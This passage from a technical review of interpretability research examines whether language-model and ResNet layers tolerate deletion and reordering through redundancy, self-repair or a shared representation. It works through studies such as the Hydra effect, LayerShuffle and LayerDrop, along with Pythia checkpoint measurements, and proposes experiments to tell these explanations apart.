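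In a test of this account on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images, the average estimation error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. Neither result is strong evidence for a shared code. An average error of zero requires only that a feature have the same mean in every block, even if its content differs between blocks. If the stage's final output is used as $A_i$, the spread would shrink even with random updates, because fewer updates remain after each block. With ten uncorrelated updates of equal variance left, the spread is $\sqrt{10}$ times as large as with one left.

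Greff and colleagues draw a more direct observation from another group's visualisations of a single filter across three blocks. After the first block, six of the nine image patches that activated the filter most showed bright reflections and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections. The filter seems to have kept its meaning and become more selective, as expected under grade (a), common coordinates.

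Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test in a transformer, Pythia 6.9B, by replacing each of its 32 layers with the identity, one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly on their plot. But the plot shows loss, and a 10% rise in perplexity adds only about 0.1 to the loss, so these deletions could still have raised perplexity as much as those Garcia measured in other models.

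They cite the results of deleting layers from ResNets as strong support for the idea that neighbouring layers encode similar representations. Veit and colleagues had interpreted the same results as evidence that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble. Both interpretations predict that a network will survive losing a layer, so the deletion results can't show which is correct.

### How to measure self-repair

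Redundancy and self-repair can be hard to tell apart from the output alone, so researchers compare a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the component's output adds to the score (logit) of the correct next token when the final decoder decodes it straight from the residual stream. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the component (replace its output with something uninformative) and let all later layers respond.

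Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. In their example, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is gone, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The invented figures below show where such a repair could come from.

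| Contribution to the correct token's score | Intact | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 |
| A later attention head | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A later MLP | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The later head contributes 0.2 more than before, and the MLP subtracts 0.1 less. With redundancy alone, neither would change. A negative result for a head that normally helps means later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

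This measure covers only what a component writes towards the next token, so it can miss repairs to everything else that later layers use.

Researchers usually ablate by resampling, which means replacing a component's output with its output on unrelated text. Replacing it with zeros can disturb the network in ways unrelated to the lost information, as the normalisation results below illustrate.

### How large and how reliable is the repair?

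In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the attention and MLP sublayers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for facts. They replaced each sublayer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a sublayer was smaller than its direct effect, and the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input.

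"The Hydra Effect" reports that, in the examples it examined closely, ablating one attention sublayer made a later one contribute more. For instance, when attention in layer 18 was ablated, attention in layer 20 partly compensated. This self-repair, called the Hydra effect, was incomplete, and ablation still lowered the score on average. The model was trained without dropout, so this kind of compensation doesn't require a training method that switches off parts of the network.

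Late MLPs responded differently. In the intact model they lowered the score of the token that attention had raised, and after the ablation they lowered it less. An MLP can do this without any mechanism for dealing with damage. For example, if it always removes 40% of what attention writes, it will remove less when attention writes less.

The other attention sublayers after the ablated one kept almost the same direct effects. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the layers are fairly loosely coupled, with each ablation affecting only a few later layers. This loose coupling may matter more for reordering than the repair does. If most layers hardly respond when an earlier layer is missing, they will hardly respond when it runs late. However, a layer's output can change a lot even if its direct effect on one token's score stays the same.

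Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads and looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, using a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They found self-repair for many later heads, across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied too much to summarize with a single figure such as "later layers restore 70%". For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, where the model did better without the head. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between direct effect and damage.

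They trace part of the repair to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller, and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in length repairs 38% of the drop without any contribution from later layers. Overall, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to normalisation.

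That share probably overstates the benefit to the prediction, because normalisation enlarges every token's score. If the closest competitor had a score of 8, it rises to 8.16. The correct token's lead then drops from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.5 without the rescaling. So the rescaling restores 0.19 of the correct token's score but only 0.03 of its lead.

This share also depends on the ablation method. One head in the last layer of Pythia 160M was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when the head's output was resampled and on 100% when it was set to zero. Zeroing the output of another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been helping.

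Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally erase earlier contributions and erase less after an ablation. A small set of neurons accounts for most of this effect on any given prompt, and the set varies between prompts. We therefore can't identify a fixed repair mechanism in the later layers and test whether it also handles shuffled input.

### Do later layers target what is missing?

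A disturbance can shrink as it passes through the network either because later layers compensate for that specific disturbance or because they dampen disturbances in general. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, designed a test to distinguish these explanations. They skipped one whole layer at a time and compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from early and late in training.

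Skipping a layer does different amounts of damage at different checkpoints, perhaps because the missing update has grown or because the layers above have become more sensitive. To separate these explanations, Tao and colleagues measured the missing update's length relative to the residual stream at two checkpoints. They then rescaled the disturbances caused by skipping the layer to a common size, no larger than the smaller of the two, and ran the remaining layers. They measured damage with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but compares two distributions with their average and can't exceed 0.69.

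| Average over skipped layers | Pythia 160M, early | Pythia 160M, late | OLMo-2 7B, early | OLMo-2 7B, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length of the missing update | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Damage from skipping a layer | 0.072 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Damage at matched size | 0.0290 | 0.0264 | 0.0064 | 0.0062 |

In Pythia 160M, skipping a layer became more harmful during training because the layers' updates grew, even though the layers above became slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of matched size. These figures average six training runs, and sensitivity fell in five of them. It fell only for larger disturbances, and at a quarter of the full matched size the late checkpoint was more sensitive. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the skipped updates stayed nearly the same size during training and skipping layers became less harmful, but these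 figures come from a single run.

Skipping a layer can therefore do little damage even without redundancy or self-repair, if the layer's update is small or if later layers barely respond to changes in the update's direction. The updates here averaged 0.39 to 0.59 of the stream's length, which is large, although those in some layers may be much smaller.

Tao and colleagues then compared each missing update with two control vectors of the same length. One was a random vector at right angles to the missing update. The other was the same layer's update at a different token, which is a plausible vector for that layer but has the wrong content. If later layers compensate for the specific update that was lost, it should shrink more on its way to the output than either control.

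At the late Pythia checkpoint, it was about 3% smaller than the random vectors but about 3% larger than the updates from other tokens. Early in training, it had been about 10% larger than the random vectors and about 4% larger than the other tokens' updates. The researchers had decided in advance to require at least about 5% more shrinkage than both controls, consistently across runs and layers. Neither checkpoint met this requirement, so they found no targeted compensation.

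The comparison with another token's update is close to the fair control described earlier, because it uses directions in which the layer writes. The network dampened the right and wrong content about equally, which fits generic robustness better than a mechanism for restoring lost information.

The result doesn't refute the Hydra effect, though, because Tao and colleagues measured the size of the whole disturbance, while self-repair studies measure one token's score. A later head could restore much of that score by adding a vector too short to noticeably change the disturbance's overall size. Similar shrinkage also doesn't imply similar damage, since two disturbances of equal size at the output can change the prediction by very different amounts.

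Normalisation had a large effect here too. For layer 10, the last one tested, the final normalisation shrank the missing update about 43% more than it shrank random vectors, but only about 6% more than updates from other tokens. Real updates probably point partly along the residual stream, which changes its length, and normalisation cancels changes in length. A random vector at right angles to the update has less of this component, so researchers who use only random controls could mistake ordinary normalisation for targeted repair.

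### Redundant for which purpose?

Even a reliable measure of the damage from deleting layers wouldn't give each layer one fixed degree of redundancy. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) searched for the best seven or nine layers to remove from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They ran seven search methods with each of two objectives, low perplexity on web text and a wide gap between the likelihoods of right and wrong answers to commonsense questions.

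When the objective was perplexity, the methods mostly selected the same two clusters of neighbouring layers, which in Llama 3 8B were layers 9 to 12 and 22 to 26. With the question-answering objective, the selected layers were scattered through the network and varied more between methods. Among models pruned for perplexity, those with the lowest perplexity were not the most accurate on reasoning benchmarks. The six rank correlations between the two measures ranged from near zero to $-0.78$, and in five of them better perplexity went with lower accuracy.

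Each correlation rests on only seven pruned models, some of them identical or nearly identical, which makes the exact values unreliable. The two objectives also used different texts, so the data may explain part of the contrast. Kim and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the search method, which they say changes average accuracy by 1 to 3 points. In Qwen3-8B, though, the methods differed by 5.6 points with seven layers removed and by 7.5 with nine. Even so, in all three models, the layers that look spare for predicting web text mostly differ from those that look spare for answering questions.

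Their figures also limit how much redundancy can explain. Removing the seven most dispensable layers they could find raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 6.1 to 13.1. That is an increase of 0.76 in average loss, compared with 0.38 for shuffling eleven layers of Llama 2 7B. These are different models, and Llama 3 8B may have less redundancy. But if redundancy were the main reason for the tolerance, removing seven layers chosen for being dispensable shouldn't raise the loss twice as much as shuffling eleven that weren't chosen that way.

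### From deletion to reordering

Figures from the self-repair experiments don't apply directly to reordering, because those experiments all remove something, whereas reordering leaves every component running. Normalisation is the clearest case. It repairs an ablation because the stream has become shorter, but a shuffle keeps most of the updates, so the length may hardly change. If two layers normally oppose each other, running them in parallel makes the stream longer, and normalisation then weakens the correct token's score. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation's share of the repair was possibly 30% for ablated heads, but it could be close to zero, or negative, for reordered layers. Weaker erasure doesn't help either, because, as in the two-layer case, an update that arrives late escapes the layer that normally removes part of it.

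Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that self-repair is a by-product of iterative inference, in which each layer moves the current prediction closer to a good one. This is close to the account by Greff and colleagues, and a toy example shows how it could explain tolerance of both deletion and reordering. Suppose four layers each close half of the remaining distance to a target of 8. Starting from 0, they reach 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. The first layer contributes 4, but deleting it lowers the result only to 7, because the other three each start further from the target and so contribute more. Reordering the layers doesn't change the result, since they all apply the same rule.

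Running the same four layers in parallel overshoots badly, because each starts from 0 and adds 4, for a total of 16. Yet running layers 17 to 27 of Llama 2 7B in parallel raised perplexity only to 9.3, so those layers can't all be making large corrections to the same estimate. Small corrections would tolerate parallel running better. Ten layers that each close a tenth of the remaining distance cover 65% of it in sequence and 100% in parallel. So if iterative repair contributes to the tolerance of that stretch, either each layer makes only a small correction or different layers refine different things.

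Layers above the reordered block could still do the repairing. Patrawala and colleagues count resilience to swapped layers among the known signs of self-repair, but resilience alone doesn't show that a later layer changed its output in a helpful way. One can test this with the same subtraction that works for a single head:

1. Run the intact model and record the residual stream at the end of the block, along with every later update.
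2. Reorder the block and calculate how much its changed output alone would alter the correct token's score, with all later updates fixed at their recorded values.
3. Let the later layers respond normally and measure the actual change in the score.
4. Repeat step 3 with the final normalisation factor held at its recorded value, to find out how much of the difference comes from rescaling.

If the reordered block alone would lower the correct token's score by 1.0 but the score falls by only 0.6, later components have repaired 0.4. Measuring the token's lead over its competitors instead of its raw score would avoid counting a general increase in all scores as repair. A control using the reordering error from another text, scaled to the same magnitude, would show whether the later components' response is specific to the original error.

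### Repair needs some common code

Except where it comes from normalisation, self-repair depends on a later component responding to a change in the residual stream. The component doesn't need to identify which layer was removed. A layer's input is the sum of everything written to the stream so far, and Patrawala and colleagues point out that it's unclear how the next layer could isolate one contribution from that sum.

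A simple rule can both correct an excess in the intact model and fill a gap in the damaged one. Suppose a layer reads the amount $s$ of some content in the residual stream and adds $0.5 \times (0.8 - s)$. If the previous layer has written 1, this layer subtracts 0.1. If the previous layer's update is missing and $s = 0$, this layer adds 0.4.

Patrawala and colleagues observed this change of sign. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, a layer's update tended to oppose the one just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When the researchers removed the earlier update from the next layer's input, the similarity became positive in some layers, meaning that their updates now pointed partly in the direction of the missing one. The effect was strongest in the earlier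 layers. The researchers caution that removing a whole update puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that other self-repair mechanisms might be responsible.

The rule works only if the layer reads $s$ from the direction in which the previous layer writes it and adds its correction along that direction, so the two layers must represent $s$ in the same way. Backup attention heads also depend on a similar kind of shared representation. In copy suppression, one known backup mechanism, a head lowers a token's score when earlier components have already predicted it, and it suppresses the token less when that prediction is missing. This works only if the head can read the earlier components' predictions.

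Self-repair is therefore also evidence that layers share a code, but only for the layers involved and the content being repaired. This sharing could be far more limited than a space common to all the middle layers. Patrawala and colleagues describe opposing updates between immediate neighbours, while updates further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. In the Hydra example, the compensating sublayer was two layers above the ablated one. A chain of local codes, each shared by a few neighbouring layers and changing gradually with depth, would support both kinds of repair.

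## Does training produce the tolerance?

A transformer's layers start with independent random weights, so they have not yet learned a common code. If reordering them at that point barely changed the output, a learned common code couldn't be the reason. If the tolerance appears only during training, both explanations remain possible, because training can produce a common code, redundancy or weak responses between layers.

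Whether training produces the tolerance is hard to test because an untrained model's perplexity is about as bad as guessing, whatever order its layers are in. KL divergence has a similar problem. If an untrained model's logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) vary between tokens by only about 0.25, replacing them all with unrelated logits of the same size would give a KL divergence of only about $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$. A low KL divergence before training is therefore little evidence that layer order doesn't matter. Comparing two interventions on the same model is more useful, as is measuring how much the layers change the residual stream.

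### Redundancy before training

He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* that many attention sublayers are highly redundant throughout training, and that this is also true in randomly initialised models. They attribute the redundancy to three factors that limit how much attention changes the residual stream: attention concentrates on few tokens, the tokens' vectors become too alike, and attention's outputs are small. Small outputs can arise without training. If a head with random weights spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens with unrelated vectors of equal length, the average it computes is about a tenth as long as each vector.

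*What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), an earlier paper by He, Sun and colleagues in the same group, shows how much this matters for deletion. Removing eight attention sublayers from Mistral 7B lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 69.8, while removing eight MLP sublayers lowered it to 53.4. A sublayer that writes very little should also cause little damage when it runs late, so part of the tolerance of reordering may come from the architecture, though this doesn't explain the tolerance of reordered MLPs.

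In their 2024 paper, He and colleagues also tracked MAP-Neo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through training, with a checkpoint every 500 billion tokens. They measured Block Influence, which is low when a layer or sublayer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. Attention's scores stayed low and changed slowly, but those of MLPs and whole layers gradually rose. Layers therefore changed the stream more as training went on, much as the skipped updates grew in the matched-disturbance tests on Pythia 160M. If training mainly made layers redundant, we would expect their scores to fall.

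Other similarities between layers do seem to be learned. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compares attention scores, which determine the tokens that each head draws on, across layers. It proves that two layers can be expected to produce quite different scores even when they receive the same token vectors. It also compares a six-layer BERT trained on Wikipedia with one trained on random data. The similarity between layers depended more on the training data than on the test data, and the paper concludes that the similarity results from training on natural language.

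This doesn't contradict the finding about untrained models, because attention may write little from the start and only later learn to select the same tokens at several depths. The learned similarity fits the shared-space explanation, but the layers could also select the same tokens by reading different directions.

### The Pythia checkpoints

Garcia measured interchange and replacement at five points in the training of Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, from random weights to the final step, 143,000. Both models have 24 layers, and so 23 neighbouring pairs. The replacement KL minus the interchange KL, averaged over the pairs, grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in the 410M model and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the 1.4B model, though not steadily.

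Garcia concludes that training produces the gap. The numbers support that, but the gap can grow without the model becoming more tolerant of reordering. KL divergence can't be negative, so the replacement KL is at least as large as the gap. By the end of training, copying one layer over its neighbour therefore did substantial damage on average, so the layers had become harder to substitute for each other. The interchange KL could have risen, fallen or stayed the same during training. The small gap at step 0 is also about what we would expect from a model whose logits are all small, whatever its layers do.

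Most of the change came after step 1,000. For the 66 pairs of layers at most three apart, the gap in the 1.4B model was 0.026 at step 0, −0.005 at step 1,000 and 0.347 at the end of training. From step 1,000 to the end, the gap grew for 92% of the pairs in that model and 82% in the smaller one.

The gaps also vary widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. At the end of training, the largest gap in the 1.4B model was 2.36, for a pair at the edge of the network. That one pair contributes about 0.10 to the average of 0.403. The median gap was 0.067, lower than the 0.148 in the 410M model, even though the larger model had the higher average. Pairs in the middle of the stack had much smaller gaps than those at the edge. The growth in the average therefore comes partly from the sensitive ends of the network, which the shared-space explanation isn't meant to cover.

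### Small models trained from scratch

The gap between the two distances can grow while their ratio moves closer to 1. If interchange and replacement give distances of 0.02 and 0.05 early in training and 0.6 and 1.0 later, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.4, but the ratio of interchange to replacement rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so interchange has lost some of its relative advantage.

This happened in several small models that Garcia trained from scratch. The models came in pairs, and the two in each pair differed only in how they represented token positions. One used absolute encoding, which adds a learned vector for each position, and the other used rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention sublayers. The table gives the average interchange-to-replacement ratio in the 24-layer models.

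| Training steps | Absolute encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 15,000 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 30,000 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

In the 12-layer models the ratio also rose, from about 0.9 to slightly above 1. In these networks, training made the order of layers matter more relative to their identity. This counts against the view that ordinary training steadily makes layers easier to rearrange. However, the models were small and trained briefly, and averages over layer pairs at different distances can be misleading.

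Depth mattered more than the encoding. After 10,000 steps, the average ratio was 1.37 with 6 layers, 1.01 with 12 and 0.60 with 24. The values above 1 contradict Garcia's general statement that interchange never did more damage than replacement. Whether interchange does less damage seems to depend on the model's depth and the distance between the layers.

The clearest evidence on distance comes from two 16-layer models with 152 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens. Their median ratios were:

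| Distance between the layers | Absolute encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.44 |

Garcia reports that the low ratio for neighbours emerged during training in both models. The finished Qwen3-8B shows a similar pattern, so ordinary training can produce it even in a small network.

The sum over inverted pairs could explain the rise with distance. Interchanging layers one, two, three and four apart inverts 1, 3, 5 and 7 pairs. If each inverted pair added an unrelated error of equal size, the interchange KL would grow roughly in those proportions. The ratios grow more slowly, by factors of 2.3, 3.4 and 4.1 in the rotary model, perhaps because replacement also does more damage between distant layers. A code that changes gradually with depth would also produce a rise with distance, so the pattern fits both explanations.

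These models were not very tolerant in absolute terms. The average interchange KL for pairs of layers up to four apart was 2.10 with rotary encoding and 3.42 with absolute encoding. A low ratio can simply mean that replacement was even worse.

### The Jacobians

To find out how strongly layers can respond to one another, Garcia estimated each layer's Jacobian norm, the most it can amplify a small change to its input, by repeatedly adjusting the direction of the change. In GPT-2 Medium, the norms fall with depth almost until the end. In Pythia 410M, they are lowest in layers 6 to 12, at 1.05 to 1.53. They are higher on both sides, peaking at 4.6 and 5.1 in layers 3 and 5 and climbing to 12.3 at the last layer. Garcia suggests that such strongly amplifying layers develop only in deep models after long training.

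That comparison used finished models, and the Jacobians were not tracked across the Pythia checkpoints, so we can't tell when the profile appeared. The 12-layer models trained from scratch complicate the account further because their norms were 247 to 370 in layers 2 to 10, far above anything in Pythia.

However, these norms may not be comparable between models. With pre-normalisation, if a stream is 100 times shorter, the same small change rotates it 100 times as far, which makes the Jacobian norm 100 times larger. Much of the difference could therefore come from the scale of the stream. Kim and Lim's measure, the length of $\delta_{ij}$ relative to the later layer's update, would be better. Tracking that ratio and the interchange KL through training would show whether tolerance changes with the strength of the responses.

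### Training a model on shuffled layers

In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers to work in any layer order. They started from two pretrained 12-layer image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, and continued training them with a new random layer order for every batch of images. Nothing else about the training had to change, because the error signal passes back through the layers in the reverse of the order they ran. For comparison, they also trained the original models further in the normal order. The table gives average accuracy over five networks.

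| Model and dataset | Order at test time | Trained in normal order | Trained in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Normal | 82.6% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Random | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Normal | 81.2% | 76.6% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Random | 0.1% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Normal | 89.6% | 64.4% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Random | 0.6% | 54.3% |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | Normal | 87.3% | 75.0% |
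| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | Random | 0.5% | 65.0% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, so random order reduced the ordinary models to chance accuracy. Residual connections and standard training are evidently not enough for a transformer to work with its layers in any order. But this shuffle moves all 12 layers, including the first and last, which are fragile in language models too. The ordinary vision transformers might tolerate a shuffle of only their middle layers.

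With the right training, the same architecture kept most of its accuracy when its layers ran in random order. This training lowered its accuracy in the normal order by 5 to 25 percentage points. These models still did better in the normal order than in random order, and Freiberger and colleagues think this is probably because the models had first learned in the normal order.

### Do the retrained layers share one uniform space?

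Training in random order pushes layers to accept each other's output about as strongly as any training could, but it doesn't require representations to look the same at every depth. In one variant, each layer had a small linear classifier that predicted the layer's current position from its output, and the classifiers were right 99.99% of the time. The layers weren't told their positions, so the information must have come from their inputs. However, the training rewarded layers for making their position easy to read, so it may be less clear in other models.

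Freiberger and colleagues also examined one layer of a network trained with its layers in random order but without these classifiers. They recorded the layer's outputs for 1,000 images with the layer at different positions, then plotted them in two dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Outputs from different positions fell in different regions. These regions had no sharp borders, except that outputs from positions near the input formed a separate group. The same plot for an ordinary vision transformer showed only rough trends.

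This is evidence against one uniform space in which every depth produces the same distribution of vectors, but not against common coordinates, grade (a). Suppose every layer adds 1 to a counter coordinate and leaves the meanings of all other directions unchanged. A linear classifier could then perfectly separate the outputs of positions 3 and 9, even though the same direction would still mark plurals at both.

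A two-dimensional plot can't distinguish this case from one in which the content moves to new directions. Each output combines the vectors of all the image's patches into more than 150,000 numbers, and UMAP doesn't preserve directions or long distances between outputs. The outputs also seem to include the residual stream that the layer received, so part of the separation may come from earlier layers. A better test would subtract the average output at each position, then check whether a classifier fitted to the image's content at one position still works at another.

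A second measurement was the size of the update each layer adds. In the retrained network, layers tended to add larger updates near their original positions than far from them. Update size depended much less on position in the ordinary network. Freiberger and colleagues infer that a retrained layer contributes less when its input is unlike what it learned to process, so the skip connection passes the stream on almost unchanged. The network could then tolerate reordering without each layer doing useful work at every position.

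The layers that land near their original positions probably don't account for all of the shuffled model's accuracy. In a random order of 12 layers, an average of 2.8 end up within one position of where they started. The retrained ViT-B/16 reached only about 18% accuracy with just three layers run in their original sequence, compared with 62.8% with all 12 in random order. The displaced layers therefore seem to contribute something, although three layers left after pruning are not quite the same as three that happen to land near their original positions.

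### Does training for redundancy help?

Lad and colleagues suggested dropout as one reason GPT-2 is more tolerant than Pythia. Controlled experiments on translation models partly support the idea. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) finds that models trained with less dropout have fewer unimportant components, so dropout seems to make more of a network dispensable. But models trained on more data also have fewer unimportant components. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different data, which could also explain the difference in tolerance.

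Garcia's work on position encoding shows that such comparisons can mislead. GPT-2 uses absolute encoding and Pythia uses rotary encoding, and across the public models the gap between replacement and interchange seemed to follow this difference. In matched models trained from scratch, the encoding mattered much less than the distance between layers. Switching off the rotation in Qwen3-8B made the relative gap slightly larger in 10 of 12 pairs; if the rotation were responsible, the gap should have shrunk. The dropout explanation for GPT-2 has not been tested comparably here, and it remains a guess based on models that differ in many ways.

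LayerDrop applies the same idea to whole layers by skipping some at random during training, much as the older method of stochastic depth does with blocks in residual image networks. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) found that training with a higher drop rate helps when many layers will later be removed. Removing every other layer worked well, but removing a run of consecutive layers was harmful. This fits what layers encounter in training. At a drop rate of 0.2, the layer directly below a given layer is skipped in 20% of passes, but the four layers directly below it are all skipped in only 0.16%.

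Freiberger and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for the question of order. They retrained the same ViT-B/16 either with LayerDrop at a rate of 0.2 or with random layer order. With 9 of the 12 layers in the normal sequence, both versions kept an accuracy of 70% to 80%. When the layers ran in random order, the LayerDrop version failed regardless of how many remained, while the accuracy of the version trained in random order declined gradually as layers were removed.

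So a network can learn to tolerate missing layers without learning to tolerate a random order. LayerDrop trains each layer on inputs that lack some earlier updates, but those inputs never contain updates from later layers. Training in random order exposes layers to both conditions to some extent, since a layer that runs early also lacks most of the updates it would normally receive. The LayerDrop result is evidence that redundancy alone does not explain tolerance of arbitrary reordering. It is weaker evidence about the middle layers of language models, because the test also moved the first and last layers.

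Training can also increase tolerance without any shuffling, as it did for the models in the block-swap experiments that gained layers during training.

### Removing the residual connections

The test Sun and colleagues proposed, on models without residual connections, would be hard to interpret. A collapse in performance after reordering would fit both their hypothesis that layers need these connections to share a representation and the robustness explanation. Without residual connections, two layers compute $g_2(g_1(x))$, and swapping them gives $g_1(g_2(x))$. No part of the original vector bypasses either layer, so removing the connections removes both the reason for common coordinates and the paths that might have carried the prediction.

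Weakening the residual connections would give more gradual results. Each layer could compute $\alpha x + g(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Unless the layers restore it, about 35% of a vector's original length remains after ten layers at $\alpha = 0.9$, and only 0.1% at $\alpha = 0.5$. An experimenter could train models with several values of $\alpha$, compare their tolerance of reordering with how well probes transfer between their layers, and also test them with random disturbances of matched size. If a lower $\alpha$ reduced probe transfer and tolerance of reordering but left tolerance of random disturbances unchanged, that would support the shared-space explanation.

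Another design would keep the residual connections but rotate the whole stream by a fixed random rotation $R_\ell$ after each layer:

$$x_{\ell+1} = R_\ell\,(x_\ell + g_\ell(x_\ell))$$

Apart from details of the normalisation, such a network can compute the same functions as an ordinary one, because each layer can learn its weights in the rotated coordinates. It would have the same paths and could develop the same redundancy. But if a layer were moved while the rotations stayed in place, it would read and write in the wrong directions. If the network tolerated reordering as well as an ordinary one, common coordinates would not be necessary for tolerance. If reordering made its performance collapse, tolerance would depend on directions staying fixed across depth. It would not necessarily depend on layers using each other's updates, because Toy A, whose layers never interact, would fail this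 test too.
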